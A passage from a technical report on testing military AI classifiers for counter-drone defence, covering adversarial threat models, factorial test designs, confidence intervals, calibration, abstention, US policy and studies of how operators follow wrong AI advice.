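### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

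*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) provides a general framework for the threat model. An attacker may want to pass off a harmful input as harmless, keep legitimate users out or extract confidential information, and may target particular inputs or as many as possible. The framework also lists what the attacker may know about the classifier and what the attacker can change. The table applies it to a hostile drone pilot.

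| Part of the framework | Assumption about the pilot |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the label "transit" on a strike until 300 m |
| Knowledge of the training data | None |
| Knowledge of the input features | Knows that the site has a radar and a camera |
| Knowledge of the model and its parameters | None |
| Feedback | Sees whether the defenders react, but no labels |
| Access to training data | None, so only new flights can be manipulated |
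| Control over how common each class is | None, because the pilot has no decoys |
| Control over individual examples | Can manipulate every strike but no deliveries |
| Control over features | Can change path, speed and time of day if the drone can still reach its target |

The tester uses these assumptions to work out which attack best serves the goal, then applies it to the test flights. Biggio and colleagues assume a rational attacker, so a tester who follows their framework may overlook a clumsy manoeuvre that happens to work. The assumptions about what the pilot knows may also be wrong, so it is worth repeating the test with a better-informed pilot, much as DARPA's SABER programme plans to vary its red team's access.

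Testing at several severity levels can reveal differences between classifiers that a test at one level could miss. Biggio and colleagues compared eight versions of a spam filter against simulated spammers who knew the filter's parameters and could insert harmless words into each message or disguise suspicious ones. Without an attack, all eight versions performed about equally well. As the number of altered words rose, some got worse much faster than others, and one did best throughout. After 30 to 50 alterations, depending on the version, every spam message got through. Testing only with no alterations or only with 50 would therefore have shown almost no difference between the versions.

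Another example concerns sensor fusion. A system that combined fingerprint and face recognition wrongly accepted 0.1% of impostors when they faked neither trait. Impostors with a perfect copy of only the user's face got in 10% of the time, and those with a perfect copy of only the fingerprint got in about 70% of the time. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic, but the result contradicts the common belief that an attacker has to fool both sensors.

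### Factors, severity levels and labels

A factor is anything that the tester varies on purpose. The drone example has five, each with four severity levels.

| Factor | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the camera | 100% | 33% | 13% | 4.5% |
| Gap in the radar track | None | 5 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Radar signal-to-noise ratio | Full | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| Delay of the camera data | None | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s |
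| Error in the truck's position | None | 10 m | 50 m | 150 m |

Stating the levels in physical units, rather than as "mild" or "severe", lets readers compare them with weather records or with the behaviour of a jammed navigation receiver.

The tester then checks whether each degraded flight's label is still correct and whether the remaining data could support it. During a 20-second gap, for example, a probe could turn around unseen, so the data may no longer reveal the drone's purpose even though that purpose has not changed. The tester should decide before the trials whether abstention counts as a correct answer for such flights. Dropping them afterwards would make long gaps look easier than they are.

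The baseline is the classifier's score on the same flights with every factor at level 0. If recall for strikes is 85% with a ten-second gap, the gap may have lowered recall by ten points or not at all, depending on the baseline.

### Sixteen conditions instead of 1,024

Five factors with four levels each give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. At 20 strikes per combination, the tester would need 20,480 flights for that intent alone. An orthogonal array is a smaller set of combinations in which, for any two factors, every pair of levels occurs equally often. Here, 16 combinations are enough for every pair to occur once.

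The table's rows give the lighting and its columns give the radar gap. The three digits in each cell are the severity levels for radar signal, camera delay and position error, in that order.

| | No gap | 5 s | 10 s | 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% light | 000 | 111 | 222 | 333 |
| 33% light | 123 | 032 | 301 | 210 |
| 13% light | 231 | 320 | 013 | 102 |
| 4.5% light | 312 | 203 | 130 | 021 |

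The array can miss failures that require three or more factors to coincide. Its only condition with the least light and the longest gap is 021, where the radar signal is at full strength. If the classifier fails only when that light level and gap coincide with a weak radar signal, testing all 16 conditions will not reveal the problem. The array contains 16 of the 64 possible combinations of levels for any three factors, so it leaves out 480 of the 640 combinations across all ten sets of three.

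An array of 64 conditions would cover every three-way combination of levels. A precaution that needs fewer trials is to add the condition with every factor at level 3, which is not among the 16.

The array also shows little about causes. Each condition contains ten pairs of levels that occur in no other condition, so after a failure the tester has to reset one factor at a time to find out which of them matter. Averages for a single factor can mislead too. Light and gap together determine the radar level in this array, so errors due to a particular mix of darkness and gaps may look like a radar effect.

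### Grids, random samples and searches

A fixed grid, such as the 16 conditions or the full 1,024, is easy to repeat but doesn't test values between its levels. If a software fault causes errors only when a gap lasts between 7 and 8 seconds, a grid with gaps of 5, 10 and 20 seconds will miss it.

Random sampling can include any value. If the tester draws conditions as often as they occur in use, the share of failures estimates the failure rate in use. However, random sampling is slow to find rare combinations. If the tester draws the four levels of each factor with equal probability, a given combination of levels for three factors appears in 1 of 64 conditions on average, and the tester needs 191 conditions for a 95% chance of including it. Sixteen random conditions have only a 64% chance of including a given pair of levels, whereas the array always includes it.

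Latin hypercube sampling spreads random conditions more evenly. For $n$ conditions, it divides the range of each factor into $n$ equal slices and draws one value from each. With 20 conditions and gaps of up to 20 seconds, exactly one gap falls between 7 and 8 seconds.

A search uses earlier results to choose the next condition. It might start from a strike that the classifier labels correctly, lengthen the gap slightly, and keep the change if the confidence in "strike" falls. Repeating this with all the factors often finds a failure much sooner than random sampling. But the search can get stuck where every small change raises the confidence, even if a very different condition would cause an error.

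### The Atlatl wargame

*Adversarial Experimentation in Atlatl* (2025), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, combines random sampling with search. Atlatl is a computer wargame on a map of hexagons. According to *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (2024), its combat model is deliberately simple to allow quick experiments, and the score depends on kills, losses and control of urban areas. The thesis tests programs that play the game, but the same method could test a scenario classifier.

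Two of the three programs follow scripts, and the third, Pascal, is a neural network trained on the small scenario used for the test. Latin hypercube sampling produced 20,000 variations of this kind of scenario. For each one, the thesis compares the score of a Blue-against-Red match with that of a Red-against-Red match. The second match presumably serves as a baseline, because a side with far fewer units will do badly whichever program controls it.

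The thesis then uses Sobol indices to identify the most influential features of a scenario. The basic index for a factor $X_i$ is the share of the variation in the result $Y$ that the factor explains by itself:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

Suppose a classifier is wrong whenever darkness and a radar gap occur together, and always right otherwise. If each fault independently affects half of the flights, accuracy is 50% in the dark and 100% in the light. The variance of these two accuracies is 0.0625 and the variance of the individual results is 0.1875, so the index for darkness is 1/3. The index for the gap is also 1/3, and the remaining third comes from the combination. The indices depend on the ranges the tester chooses. A factor that hardly varies in the test will have an index near zero, even if it could do great harm in use.

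The scripted programs did worst when the two sides had unequal forces or the opponent changed. The neural network was more sensitive to the scenario's length and to unfamiliar clusters of terrain, which is unsurprising because it was trained on a single scenario. A neighbourhood search, which looks for harmful changes close to an existing scenario, then lowered performance by up to 65%. It was more efficient than differential evolution, which repeatedly combines a population of candidate scenarios, and lowered scores further. Changing the terrain near the centre of the map revealed particularly consistent weaknesses.

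The 65% drop is the largest, not a typical one. It also comes from a simple game, so it may be weak evidence of how the same programs would do in a more realistic simulation.

### Failure rates from a search

A search concentrates on conditions where the system fails, so the share of failures among its trials does not estimate the failure rate in use. If 10 of the 1,024 drone conditions cause errors and all conditions are equally common in use, the failure rate is about 1%. But if those 10 conditions are close together, a search may find them and record 8 failures in 40 trials, or 20%. Further trials in the same area could raise this share even though the classifier is no worse.

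A tester can correct for an uneven choice of conditions if the probabilities are known. Suppose half of the test flights take place at dusk, compared with 5% of flights in use. If the classifier fails on 40% of dusk flights and 2% of the others, the failure rate is 21% in the test. In use, it is

$$0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 3.9\%.$$

In a search, each condition depends on earlier results, so the probabilities needed for this correction are usually unknown.

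Failures found by search are more relevant to an intelligent opponent, who also chooses the conditions. Biggio and colleagues model the data in use as a mixture of manipulated and ordinary examples. If opponents manipulate a share $a$ of strikes, the recall is

$$R = (1-a)R_0 + aR_1,$$

where $R_0$ is the recall for ordinary strikes and $R_1$ the recall for manipulated ones. With $R_0 = 90\%$ and $R_1 = 40\%$, recall is 85% if opponents manipulate one strike in ten and 40% if they manipulate all of them. Since nobody knows $a$ in advance, a test report should give $R_0$ and $R_1$ separately.

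A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that none exist. In the reflector study by Lemeire and colleagues, some search methods run against the same classifier found far more failures than others.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 independent strikes correctly. Its true recall may not be exactly 90%, because another 100 strikes would probably give a different count. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would include the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. One common method uses the formula

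$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ the number of trials and $z = 1.96$. For 90 correct labels in 100 trials, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. For 18 in 20, which is also 90%, it runs from 70% to 97%.

A classifier that makes no errors in a test may still have a true failure rate above zero. With a failure rate of $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of roughly $3/n$. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. To support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 such trials.

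With 20 different strikes in each of the 16 drone conditions, the tester needs 320 flights. Each level of each factor occurs in four conditions, so 80 strikes contribute to its average. The recall estimate for a single condition is much less certain. Even if the true recall is 90% in every condition, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will have a measured recall of 75% or less. The tester should therefore repeat the worst condition with new flights before concluding that it is a real weakness.

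### Many frames of one vehicle

These calculations assume independent trials, but 300 video frames of one truck are not independent. The frames share the same paint, background, weather and camera, so if the classifier recognises the truck in one frame, it will probably recognise it in the next. The video is closer to one trial than to 300 as evidence that the classifier recognises trucks in general, and a single successful trial leaves an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate.

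For groups of related frames, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the total number of frames, $m$ the number in each group and $\rho$ the correlation between errors within a group. With a correlation of 0.5, 300 frames of one truck are worth about two independent trials. Ten frames of each of 30 trucks are worth about 55, so it is usually better to film more trucks than to film one for longer.

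Simulated flights can have the same problem, and those from a single AeroIntent trajectory program do. Similarly, a tester who applies all 16 conditions to the same 20 recorded strikes has only 20 independent flights, not 320. Reusing flights is still a good way to compare conditions, because differences in the scores then can't come from differences between flights.

### The pass rule and retests

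Suppose the requirement is a recall of at least 80% for strikes, and the tester plans 100 independent flights. Under a strict pass rule, the whole 95% interval might have to lie above 80%, which takes at least 88 correct labels. A classifier with a true recall of 80% would then pass only 2.5% of the time, while one with a true recall of 90% would pass about 80% of the time. If a one-in-five chance of rejecting the better classifier is too high, the tester can plan more flights. Lowering the pass mark after the trials would reject fewer good classifiers, but it would also let more bad ones through.

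Repeated attempts weaken the rule. If a developer submits ten versions, each with a true recall of 80%, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass on fresh flights. A developer who sees the test flights after each attempt can also fit later versions to them. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a presentation by the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO), recommends saving data for later tests because the first split between training and test data will almost certainly be wrong.

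Changing a model can also introduce errors in conditions it used to handle well. For example, training for low light made one of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detectors worse in most of the other conditions. A retest should therefore cover every test condition, not just those the developer tried to improve.

Retraining on data from the field creates another risk, because an attacker may have influenced that data. Biggio and colleagues simulated this with two versions of a program that detects unusual network traffic. The version that did slightly better without an attack became the worse of the two when the attacker supplied about 1% of the training data. The other version's performance hardly changed until the attacker's share exceeded 30%.

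### A common interface for models, data and perturbations

Repeating a test on every new version takes much less work if the software components are compatible. MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering) gives them a common interface within JATIC, the Pentagon programme that also supports NRTK and HEART. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* describes MAITE as a standard way to evaluate a model across a set of test conditions.

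In such a pipeline, a dataset supplies images and their correct labels in an agreed format. A perturbation alters the images, the model labels them, and a metric compares its labels with the correct ones. NRTK's sensor effects can serve as the perturbation step, which MAITE calls an augmentation. To test a retrained classifier, the tester replaces only the model. To make the result repeatable, the tester also has to record the data and software versions and the random seed that determines the simulated noise.

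CDAO limited JATIC to testing AI models rather than whole systems, with an initial focus on image classification and object detection. NRTK provides MAITE adapters for the same two tasks. Testing a scenario classifier on tracks would probably require writing an adapter for them and adding perturbations such as gaps, delays and identity swaps. A common interface also doesn't determine how many independent flights the dataset should contain. CDAO lists "how much test is enough?" among the problems that AI makes worse.

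### Official guidance in the United States

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational and live-fire tests of AI systems. Operational tests examine whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions, and live-fire tests examine how well it survives attack and how lethal it is. Live-fire tests of AI must include attempts to deceive the system (evasion), poison its data, query it or extract information from it. Tests of the AI model alone "may" include adversarial attacks. The manual sets no minimum attack strength, number of trials or pass mark, so two programmes could both comply with tests of very different difficulty.

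The rules for test data require testers to withhold from the developers an independent dataset that shares no examples with the training data. The dataset must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike those in training. Testers must also combine the live system with simulation to explore failures and degraded states safely.

The manual requires testers to define what makes a test adequate. It suggests, as one measure, checking whether the test data contains the combinations of features expected in operations, which is similar to checking that an array covers every pair of levels. Its glossary defines combinatorial testing more broadly, as an attempt to test "all possible interactions" of a system's inputs, and the 16 drone conditions would fall far short of that.

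After a system enters service, the programme manager must have criteria for when to run new tests, and testers must help detect changes in the data promptly. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or to generative AI, such as a chatbot that drafts intelligence reports. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a classifier such as AeroMIR, which adapts a vision-language model but only chooses among five labels.

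The department's 2025 guidebook acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can affect the output. It recommends involving testers from the start of development, when changes are cheaper.

More recent policy places more emphasis on speed. A January strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, lists test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" must be removed. It creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law, which might include parts of the manual. It also calls for the military to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, so a full retest of each new model would have to fit within that period.

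The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the Pentagon's oversight of AI in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts in February, and 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete in April. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO also surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different AI project. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these answers are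 across the department, and some projects were still at an early stage.

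## Reading the failures: wrong labels, false confidence and the human decision

After the trials, the tester has a list of flights that the classifier labelled wrongly. Sorting these errors by consequence and choosing a measure for each group is more useful than relying on average accuracy, which counts every error equally.

| Failure | Possible consequence | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Missed threat | The defenders do nothing about a strike | Recall for strikes |
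| False threat | The defenders shoot down a delivery drone | Share of harmless flights labelled "strike", and precision |
| Confident label for an unknown object | Nobody takes a second look | Share of unknown objects labelled with high confidence |
| Label that flips between moments | The operator hesitates or acts on a wrong label | Label changes per flight while the intent stays the same |
| Collapse in one condition | The classifier fails for as long as the condition lasts | Accuracy in the worst condition |

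Two classifiers that each mislabel ten of 1,000 flights are 99% accurate, even if one misses ten strikes and the other labels ten deliveries "strike".

A collapse in accuracy under a rare condition also has little effect on the average. A classifier that is right on 96% of 950 flights in clear weather and 40% of 50 flights in sleet is 93% accurate overall. If the test set contains no unknown objects, confident labels for such objects do not affect the average.

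Label flips can go unnoticed if a classifier is judged by accuracy alone. A classifier that outputs a label every second for a minute is 90% accurate whether it is wrong for the first six seconds or for one second in every ten, but the label changes once in the first case and can change 12 times in the second. Software could remove these flips by showing a new label only after three identical results in a row, but a correct label would then appear two seconds later, and a drone at 20 m/s flies 40 m in that time.

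### Rare threats and false alarms

Most alerts can be false even if the classifier is usually right, because harmless flights are so much more common than hostile ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of tracks that are hostile, $r$ the share of hostile tracks that trigger an alert, and $f$ the share of harmless tracks that trigger one. The share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

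If 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, a system with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate produces 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so about 15% of its alerts are correct. If rain lowers the detection rate to 80% and raises the false alarm rate to 15%, the system produces 8 correct alerts and about 149 false ones, and only about 5% are correct. Overall accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, which looks much less serious.

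A test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks would hide the problem, because with the same detection and false alarm rates, 95% of alerts would be correct in good conditions and 84% in the rain. A precision figure therefore means little unless the report also gives the share of hostile tracks.

Finding every hostile track would also help little, raising the share of correct alerts only from 15% to 17% at a false alarm rate of 5%. For half of the alerts to be correct at a detection rate of 90%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. Whether 15% is acceptable depends on how quickly someone can check an alert. Sixty alerts a day may be manageable if a glance through a camera is enough to check each one, but sixty in ten minutes would probably not be.

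### Expected calibration error

An operator could use the classifier's confidence to decide which alerts to check first, provided that it matches how often the labels are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The tester sorts the labels into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct labels:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|.$$

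Here $n_b$ is the number of labels in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose one bin has 60 labels with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are correct, and another has 40 labels with an average confidence of 0.6, of which 24 are correct. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.15 in the first bin and equals it in the second, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.09$.

ECE is also an average over all predictions, so it can hide dangerous overconfidence in one label. The classifier with 10 hostile tracks among 1,000 is right 95% of the time in good conditions. If it gave every label a confidence of 0.95, its ECE would be almost zero, yet only 15% of its "hostile" labels would be correct. Testers can catch this problem by measuring calibration separately for each label.

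### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows whether the classifier's errors are among its least confident labels. The tester sets a threshold $t$ and withholds every label with a confidence below it. Coverage is the share of cases that still get a label, and risk is the error rate among them:

$$\text{coverage} = P(\text{confidence} \ge t), \qquad \text{risk} = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{confidence} \ge t).$$

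Repeating this for many thresholds gives the curve. If 20 of 100 labels are wrong and those 20 have the lowest confidence, risk falls from 20% at full coverage to zero at 80% coverage. If the errors are spread evenly across confidence levels, risk stays at 20% however many labels the classifier withholds. The area between the measured curve and the best possible one, called the excess area, summarises how badly confidence separates right labels from wrong ones.

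### Confidence under degradation

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured calibration and the value of abstention for 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial scenes. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier trained on clean images turns those numbers into a label. The researchers simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five severity levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all encoders and four datasets.

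| Severity level | Cloud | Sensor noise | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 3 | 34 | 15 | 66 |
| 5 | 15 | 8 | 47 |

On clean images, the average ECE was about 0.04. At cloud level 3, it was above 0.2 for all but one encoder, and at level 5 it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Some of the lost accuracy was probably unavoidable, because cloud covers the whole image at level 5. But a classifier could respond to an unreadable image with low confidence, and nearly all the encoders became overconfident instead.

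Tests on clean images were little help in choosing an encoder that would be well calibrated under cloud. The rank correlation between ECE on clean images and ECE at cloud level 3 was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation.

Abstention helped least on heavily degraded images, where it was most needed. Withholding the least confident 10% of labels made the rest more accurate on clean images, but this gain shrank towards zero as the degradation got stronger. The excess area rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 on images with level 3 cloud.

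Lehmann and colleagues also tried three remedies. Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's scores by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a separate set of images. Because that set was clean, the method had almost no effect under cloud. At level 3, the ECE of encoders trained on satellite or aerial images rose from 0.400 to 0.403. Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat at that level but left large errors. A Gaussian process, a statistical model with built-in uncertainty, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. The researchers did not retrain the encoders, so a fully retrained system might behave differently.

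*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found a related problem in a system that keeps adjusting itself to incoming images. It measured ECE separately for correct and incorrect labels, and both values rose as the corruption became more severe. ECE equals one minus the average confidence when all the labels are correct, and the average confidence when they are all wrong. The system's average confidence therefore fell for correct labels and rose for wrong ones.

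A classifier can also keep separating the classes well while its confidence becomes unreliable. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a test of medical image encoders, two encoders still separated the classes well on corrupted images of skin lesions, but their expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about 0.1. Across 43 comparisons, the losses in calibration and in class separation had a correlation of only 0.63, so testing one is a poor substitute for testing the other.

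Some newer methods do better. When classifiers trained on photographs labelled sketches, their ECE was above 0.55 without the method in *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) and often below 0.15 with it. The training method in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) kept ECE low at every severity level without making it worse on clean images. The paper also reports that a rival method, which alters training images heavily, did well on synthetic corruption but poorly on real changes of conditions. These results all come from civilian images, so they do not establish how well the methods would work on radar tracks or thermal video.

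### Unknown objects and attacks on the detector

A common way to reject unknown objects is to set a minimum confidence. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes that this assumes unknown objects get low scores. The assumption is weakest for objects that resemble a known class. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, explain that the internal features of such objects overlap with those of the known class, so the classifier assigns them unjustifiably high confidence. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) concludes that high confidence does not mean the evidence is sufficient to accept the label. A new type of attack drone that resembles a known type may therefore be harder to reject than a weather balloon.

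Dedicated detectors calculate a separate score $S(x)$ for how familiar an input is, and reject the input as unknown if the score is below a threshold. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, describe how an attacker can change an unknown input slightly to raise $S(x)$, so that it passes as familiar, or change a familiar input to lower $S(x)$, so that the detector rejects it. They report that leading detectors are highly susceptible to these attacks, and that some detectors that resist one kind remain vulnerable to the other. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports that attacks on either familiar or unknown inputs make detection much less accurate.

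ROSS, a detector proposed by Stoica and colleagues, adds random noise to several copies of the input and scores each copy. It combines the median score with how much the scores vary, because scores for unknown inputs tend to vary more. In tests on everyday photographs, ROSS outperformed earlier methods under attack by up to 40 points on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation. Earlier defences that seemed robust often failed against attacks designed for them, so a tester should attack the complete detector, including its noise.

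The system in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) identified over 80% of adversarial radar images of the MSTAR vehicles, with false alarms on fewer than 20% of ordinary ones. If adversarial images were as rare as one in 100, a detector with rates of exactly 80% and 20% would be right in about 4% of its alarms.

### When abstention helps

Abstention is useful if the withheld labels are wrong more often than the rest and if someone can do better with those cases, for instance by pointing another camera at the drone. Suppose a wrong label costs $C_w$ and a withheld one $C_a$. With $p$ for the probability that the label is right, abstention is cheaper when

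$$(1-p)\,C_w > C_a.$$

If a wrong label is ten times as bad as a withheld one, the classifier should abstain whenever $p$, the probability that its label is right, is below 0.9. An overconfident classifier that assigns a confidence of 0.95 to labels that are right 60% of the time will give labels that it should withhold.

The average can be misleading here too. Suppose ten of 1,000 flights are strikes, and a classifier abstains on 20 flights and labels the other 980 correctly. Its coverage is 98% and its risk is zero, but it might have abstained on all ten strikes. A classifier can also abstain for too long. If the operator needs a label by the time a drone is 300 m away, a strike still unlabelled at that distance is a missed threat unless someone else has recognised it.

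Someone also needs time to check the withheld cases. If an operator can check 20 tracks an hour and the classifier withholds 5% of the 300 it processes in that time, the operator can check all 15. If rain raises the share to 20%, the classifier withholds 60 tracks and 40 of them will go unchecked.

An enemy might cause the same overload with decoys or strange paint, delaying the operators' response to a real strike. If the software hides unknown objects to reduce clutter, the enemy only has to make the strike drone itself look unfamiliar. Treating every unknown object as hostile would prevent that, but would let the enemy provoke the defenders into wasting interceptors or shooting down civilian drones. The attacks on photographs show that small digital changes can push an input across the detector's threshold in either direction, but it is less certain that a physical object could do this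 reliably to a military sensor. A tester can at least count the withheld labels in a trial with many decoys and compare the number with what the operators can handle.

### Searching for groups of failures

A tester can measure accuracy by condition only for conditions that somebody has recorded. In the TNO study *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tried to use vision-language models to find the conditions in which a classifier does poorly automatically. One model converts each test image into a list of numbers, and images with similar content get similar numbers. The researchers subtract the average for the object's class, which leaves numbers that mostly describe the surroundings. Software groups images for which these numbers are similar, and a second model describes in a few words what ten images from each group have in common. The tester can then compare the classifier's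 accuracy between groups.

The researchers first used photographs of 93 dog breeds, because such models have typically been trained on many pictures of dogs. The classifier was 90% accurate on 887 test images. The method found nine groups, such as dogs in snow or on furniture, with accuracies from 71% to 96%. The description of the weakest group included cluttered backgrounds, low resolution and blur. This group had only 14 images, and the classifier got four wrong, where one or two errors would be normal. With nine groups, one could do this badly by chance. More than half of the images did not fit into any group.

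In a second test with known faults, the researchers added rain, snow, motion blur or black areas to the dog photographs at strengths from 20% to 80%, and accuracy fell to 38%. This time the method put every image into one of three groups. It grouped rain with snow, kept black bars mostly on their own, and grouped motion blur with images that had one large black strip. The strength of a fault did not affect the grouping, so the method can pick up mild faults. A tester still has to find out separately how strong a fault must be before the classifier fails.

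The method was less useful for military vehicles. The researchers took 289 images from three videos filmed in Ukraine. The group results imply an overall accuracy of about 78%, but accuracy was only 44% in one group of 57 images, nearly all from a single low-quality video. The automatic description of this group listed silhouette, colour, angle, background and lighting, but not the poor image quality. Calculating accuracy for each video would have revealed the same weakness, since it was 45% for that video and over 80% for the other two. When the researchers combined three military collections (2,197 images), most of the 22 groups contained images from only one collection.

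Alblas and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too few military vehicles in training and that the surroundings in the videos varied too little. In the Ukrainian test, the same model both classified and sorted the images, so the two steps may have shared weaknesses. The researchers conclude that the method does not yet allow fully automated testing but could speed up manual inspection of errors.

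### Probability hacking

A developer can also hide a classifier's weakness in one condition by choosing test data in which that condition is rare. Suppose a drone detector is 90% accurate in dry weather and 50% accurate in hail, and the buyer requires 85%. The detector scores 80% and fails if a quarter of the test takes place in hail, but it scores 85% and passes if only an eighth does.

*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) uses "probability hacking" to mean practices that produce untrustworthy accuracy figures. The term comes from statistics, where a researcher can try many analyses and publish only the one with the desired result. The paper gives two hypothetical examples from counter-drone defence.

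In one case, a start-up wins a civil contract with a neural network that detects small drones by radar. Its accuracy is good in towns and in the countryside, but all its training and validation data comes from fixed-wing drones. At a public event, attackers use a drone with rotors, and the system misses it. Nobody intended to deceive the buyer, but Janssens and Middeldorp still count this as a form of probability hacking.

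In the other case, the military demands at least 85% accuracy. The manufacturer delivers a model with that reported accuracy but refuses to disclose how it developed the model, citing trade secrets. The training data comes only from clear, dry weather, and an employee has deliberately manipulated the accuracy figure. During a hailstorm, the system raises the alarm too early. The commander trusts it and responds at once. There is no time to reload, and the base is destroyed.

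Janssens and Middeldorp propose pre-registration, in which the developer would have to record the research design, including the choice of data and all later updates. Governments would demand this when they buy the system. In the first case, pre-registration would have revealed the lack of drones with rotors. It would be less effective against an employee who falsifies results, and an independent test on data the developer has never seen would be a better safeguard. Janssens and Middeldorp also overstate their case when they write that the accuracy rate itself is unimportant as long as it is trustworthy, because a trustworthy figure of 50% could also rule out a system.

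They also worry about who gets the blame. Errors can build on one another until nobody can tell where the first one arose, a problem they call cumulative causality. A court might then hold a commander responsible for a failure that began with the manufacturer's data. In their view, commanders have to be able to trust such a system "blindly", because they cannot check its output in real time.

### Wrong advice and West Point cadets

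In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured how often people follow wrong advice. In May 2025, they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. Participants were told the adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough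 of the aircraft to check the advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer, share of all rounds (%) | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| Changed to a wrong answer, estimated share of rounds with wrong advice (%) | 8.3 | 18.2 |

The estimates in the last row adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, but the two groups may still not be fully comparable. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got only 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The public therefore had little to lose by following advice.

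The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds counted is about what the design would produce if the count included rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. Many people may therefore have been counted as rejecting correct advice because they kept a first answer that was already right.

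Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true. But a misleading accuracy figure, like the one in the hailstorm case, could then make careful users more likely to accept a wrong label.

Kahn and colleagues cannot show that military training caused the difference, and their cadets are students rather than experienced officers. The experiment also leaves out errors of omission, in which an operator does nothing because the system raised no alarm. People can also wrongly reject a system's output, as the researchers say the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified.

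### The error of human and machine together

A test of the classifier alone leaves out how people respond to its labels. Let $q$ be the classifier's error rate, $a$ the share of wrong labels that the operator accepts, and $b$ the share of correct labels that the operator changes to wrong ones. If an operator who rejects a wrong label always finds the right one, the combined error rate is

$$qa + (1-q)b.$$

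For a classifier that is 90% accurate and an operator who wrongly changes 2% of correct labels, the combined error rate is 3.8% if the operator accepts 20% of the wrong labels and 10.8% if the operator accepts 90% of them. The classifier's own test measures only $q$, which is the same in both cases.

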